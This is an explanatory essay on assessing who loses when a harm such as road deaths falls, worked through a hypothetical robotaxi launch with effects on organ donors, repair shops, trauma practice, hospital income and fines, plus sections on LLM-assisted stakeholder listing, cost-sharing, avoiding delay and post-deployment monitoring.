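If road deaths fell by 1,000 and road deaths yielded an average of 0.044 donors each, the expected loss would be 44 donors. If donors fell by 20 compared with similar places, the replacement share would be 1 − 20/44, or about 55%.

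The first step is to check that the harm really fell. People drove much less during the 2020 lockdowns, but American road deaths rose by about 7% that year, to nearly 39,000, as drivers on emptier roads went faster. In New York, speed cameras issued almost twice as many tickets a day in late March as they had a month earlier. This makes 2020 a poor year for studying how cities cope with fewer road deaths or less speeding.

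The lockdowns are more useful for finding dependencies on ordinary crashes, because crashes reported to the police fell by about 22%. American car insurers returned around $14 billion of premiums to customers that year. Repair shops lost work, though they received emergency government loans that would not be available in a normal year.

An assessor needs an event that changed the harm and little else, such as a new speed limit, a repealed helmet law or the fall in overdose deaths. The start of the COVID-19 pandemic was not such an event. The number of transplants from deceased donors in the United States fell by about half between early March and early April 2020, but mainly because hospitals were overwhelmed or afraid of infecting patients, and the year still ended with a record number of deceased donors. Even a suitable event may mislead if the fall in harm is temporary, because people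 can wait it out instead of adapting as they would have to if it were permanent.

### Using language models to list affected parties

An AI model can suggest affected people that an assessor would not have thought of. The assessor gives the model a description of the system and the harm, and asks who receives something each time the harm occurs. The model should describe the causal chain behind each suggestion and name a record that would confirm or refute it. Asking again from different points of view, such as those of a town treasurer, a nurse and a scrap dealer, should produce a longer list. A person then merges the duplicates and checks the resulting list with the other methods.

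Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2023) built AHA!, a tool for anticipating the harms of an AI system. It combines a list of people the system might affect with a list of ways it might misbehave, then asks crowd workers and a language model to describe the harm each combination could cause. It produced 4,113 examples for five imagined systems. The crowd workers and the model together gave a more varied set than either did alone. Nine responsible AI professionals looked at the results and found people and harms they thought they would otherwise have missed. They also warned that reviewing harms could become more work than thinking of them.

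Zijie Wang and colleagues (2024) tested Farsight, a tool that suggests possible users, affected people and harms while someone writes a prompt for an AI application. In a study with 42 people, those who used it became better at identifying harms on their own.

Both tests used models much weaker than today's, so they probably understate how many affected people a current model could list. But AHA! starts from an AI system behaving badly, and a better model would not fix that. If the list of behaviours contains only errors, AHA! will not identify the patient who misses a transplant because the car braked in time and the would-be donor survived. To find such cases, the assessor would have to add "works as intended" to the list.

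A model will also find well-known dependencies more easily than obscure ones. Journalists have written about the link between driverless cars and organ donors since 2014, so a model shows little skill by naming it. A fair test would use local dependencies that nobody had written about before the model was trained, perhaps from confidential town accounts. It would also count the time people spend checking weak suggestions. If a model lists 200 possible losers and each takes 15 minutes to check, the review takes 50 hours.

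### A citywide robotaxi service

Suppose a company plans to launch robotaxis in an American city of one million people, with 17,000 crashes and 100 road deaths a year. The assessor expects the service to replace a quarter of all driving. If its cars have 80% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, the city will have 20% fewer crashes, or 3,400 fewer a year. If deaths fall at the same rate, which is less certain, the service will also prevent 20 deaths a year.

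The table shows five benefits that depend on those crashes or on bad driving. The repair and hospital figures come from dividing the national revenue in Clements and Kockelman by the number of crashes. The fines come from the national average per resident, and the trauma figures are invented.

| Dependent benefit | Size now, per year | Yield | Loss, per year | Likely replacement | Time needed | Who should act |
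|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donated organs | 4.4 donors, 15 organs | 0.044 donors per death | 0.9 donors, 3 organs | None to two thirds | Years | National transplant network |
| Collision repair work | $93 million | $5,450 per crash | $18.5 million | Partial, through servicing robotaxis | 2–5 years | Repair shops, colleges, the company |
| Practice for trauma surgeons | 400 severe injuries, 150 from crashes | Under 1 per 100 crashes | 30 cases | High, through simulation and shared shifts | Months | Hospitals |
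| Hospital income from crash injuries | $71 million | $4,200 per crash | $14 million | High where other patients are waiting | Months | Hospitals |
| Fines | $25 million at most | About $60 per $100 ticket | $6 million at most | Nearly complete | One budget | Nobody |

The fines are too small to matter. The assessor estimated the loss at about 0.1% of local government revenue, and even that is an overestimate because it assumes that every fine in the city came from driving and that robotaxis would never receive one. A suburb that depends on revenue from highway tickets would need a separate entry in the assessment.

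A loss of three organs a year is too small for the city to plan around, but similar services in every American city would reduce the supply by roughly 1,000 organs a year, so the national network should prepare.

The largest financial loss is in repair work. If each worker brings in $150,000 of revenue, the loss amounts to about 120 jobs. Over a ten-year launch, about 12 jobs would disappear each year, and retirements might cover most of them. If the company replaced a quarter of the city's driving in two years, many mechanics would have to find other work quickly.

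Ranking the rows by money would be a mistake because it would put the surgeons' practice near the bottom, even though patients could suffer if surgeons lost skill. The risk is probably small if cases fall from 400 a year to 370, but a hospital already short of severe cases should consider it.

The table omits taxi drivers because their income does not depend on crashes, although they may lose more than everyone listed combined. An assessment should report their loss separately, since the city could reduce it by changing how the service works.

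### What it would cost and who should pay

The quickest way to start is to estimate an upper limit for each loss, as in the row for fines. An analyst can do that in an hour from public figures, and should stop there if even the upper limit is trivial. The remaining rows might take one person six weeks, which would cost $21,000 at $3,500 a week. A company planning a citywide service could easily afford that, but the volunteer behind a free app could not. Small projects could answer only the question about who relies on the harm, and do more only if the answer suggested a serious loss.

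Some of the work only needs to be done once. The number of donors per road death is similar from city to city, so one national estimate could serve them all. Article 27 already allows organisations to rely on earlier assessments in similar cases.

A reasonable division would be for the company deploying the AI to supply data and pay a modest fixed fee, while public agencies choose the assessor and pay for studies of public services such as transplantation. The company will profit from the deployment and holds much of the data, but charging only the company makes it more expensive to remove a harm and charges nothing to those who go on causing it. Human drivers, for example, don't pay for a study of the crashes they have. Public agencies would choose the assessor because a company could choose one who finds very little.

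### How to stop it from causing delay

Assessments can grow so long that they delay the projects they were meant to improve. The US government found that federal environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. In 2019, New York legislators approved a charge on driving into central Manhattan, partly to reduce traffic, but it began only in January 2025. An environmental assessment of more than 4,000 pages caused part of the delay, though the state's governor also suspended the plan for several months.

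In the invented city, postponing the robotaxis by a month would lead to about 1.7 more deaths and preserve about a quarter of one organ for transplant. Putting that comparison on the first page would make it harder to present a delay as the cautious choice. The assessor can do the study while the company tests its cars and applies for permits, so it adds no time. The study should have a fixed deadline, perhaps 60 days, after which unanswered questions become things to monitor.

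The law should also specify how the findings can be used. It could require a transplant network to plan for them or a hospital to give staff early notice, without making them grounds for a competitor or a town council to sue to stop the launch. But officials might then ignore the findings, so someone should have to respond to them publicly.

An exception makes sense when the loss could plausibly outweigh the gain, as forecasts suggested for chickenpox vaccination. Officials could then launch the system in a few districts first and measure both the loss and the gain.

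### What to watch after deployment

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises departments to review their assessments regularly, because risks are hard to anticipate fully during development. ISO/IEC recommends a new assessment when a system's use or surroundings change. Before the launch, an assessor looking for a dependency should name the figures to watch and record what they would probably be without the system.

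One city cannot usefully monitor its own organ supply. With an average of 4.4 road-death donors a year, chance would typically move the number up or down by about two, which would hide a loss of 0.9. Across 100 such cities, the expected number is 440 and the typical chance variation is about 21, so a loss of 88 would stand out. The transplant network should therefore combine the cities' data. It should also track hearts and lungs separately from kidneys, and count deaths on the waiting list as well as donors.

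For other benefits, a change in people's behaviour may be the earliest warning. If offences fall but police issue just as many tickets, a town may be protecting its revenue. Insurers who see fewer billing errors but more disputes should find out whether billing companies are looking for new work. A city should also check whether the harm fell as expected. If the robotaxis prevented five deaths instead of 20, most of the losses in the table would be smaller too.

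Each figure needs a threshold, a person who will act on it and a date when monitoring ends. For example, the network might agree to buy more organ-preservation machines if road-death donors fall by 15% in two years. Unless the threshold is chosen in advance, opponents of the service can treat any bad year as proof of a crisis, and supporters can dismiss it as chance.
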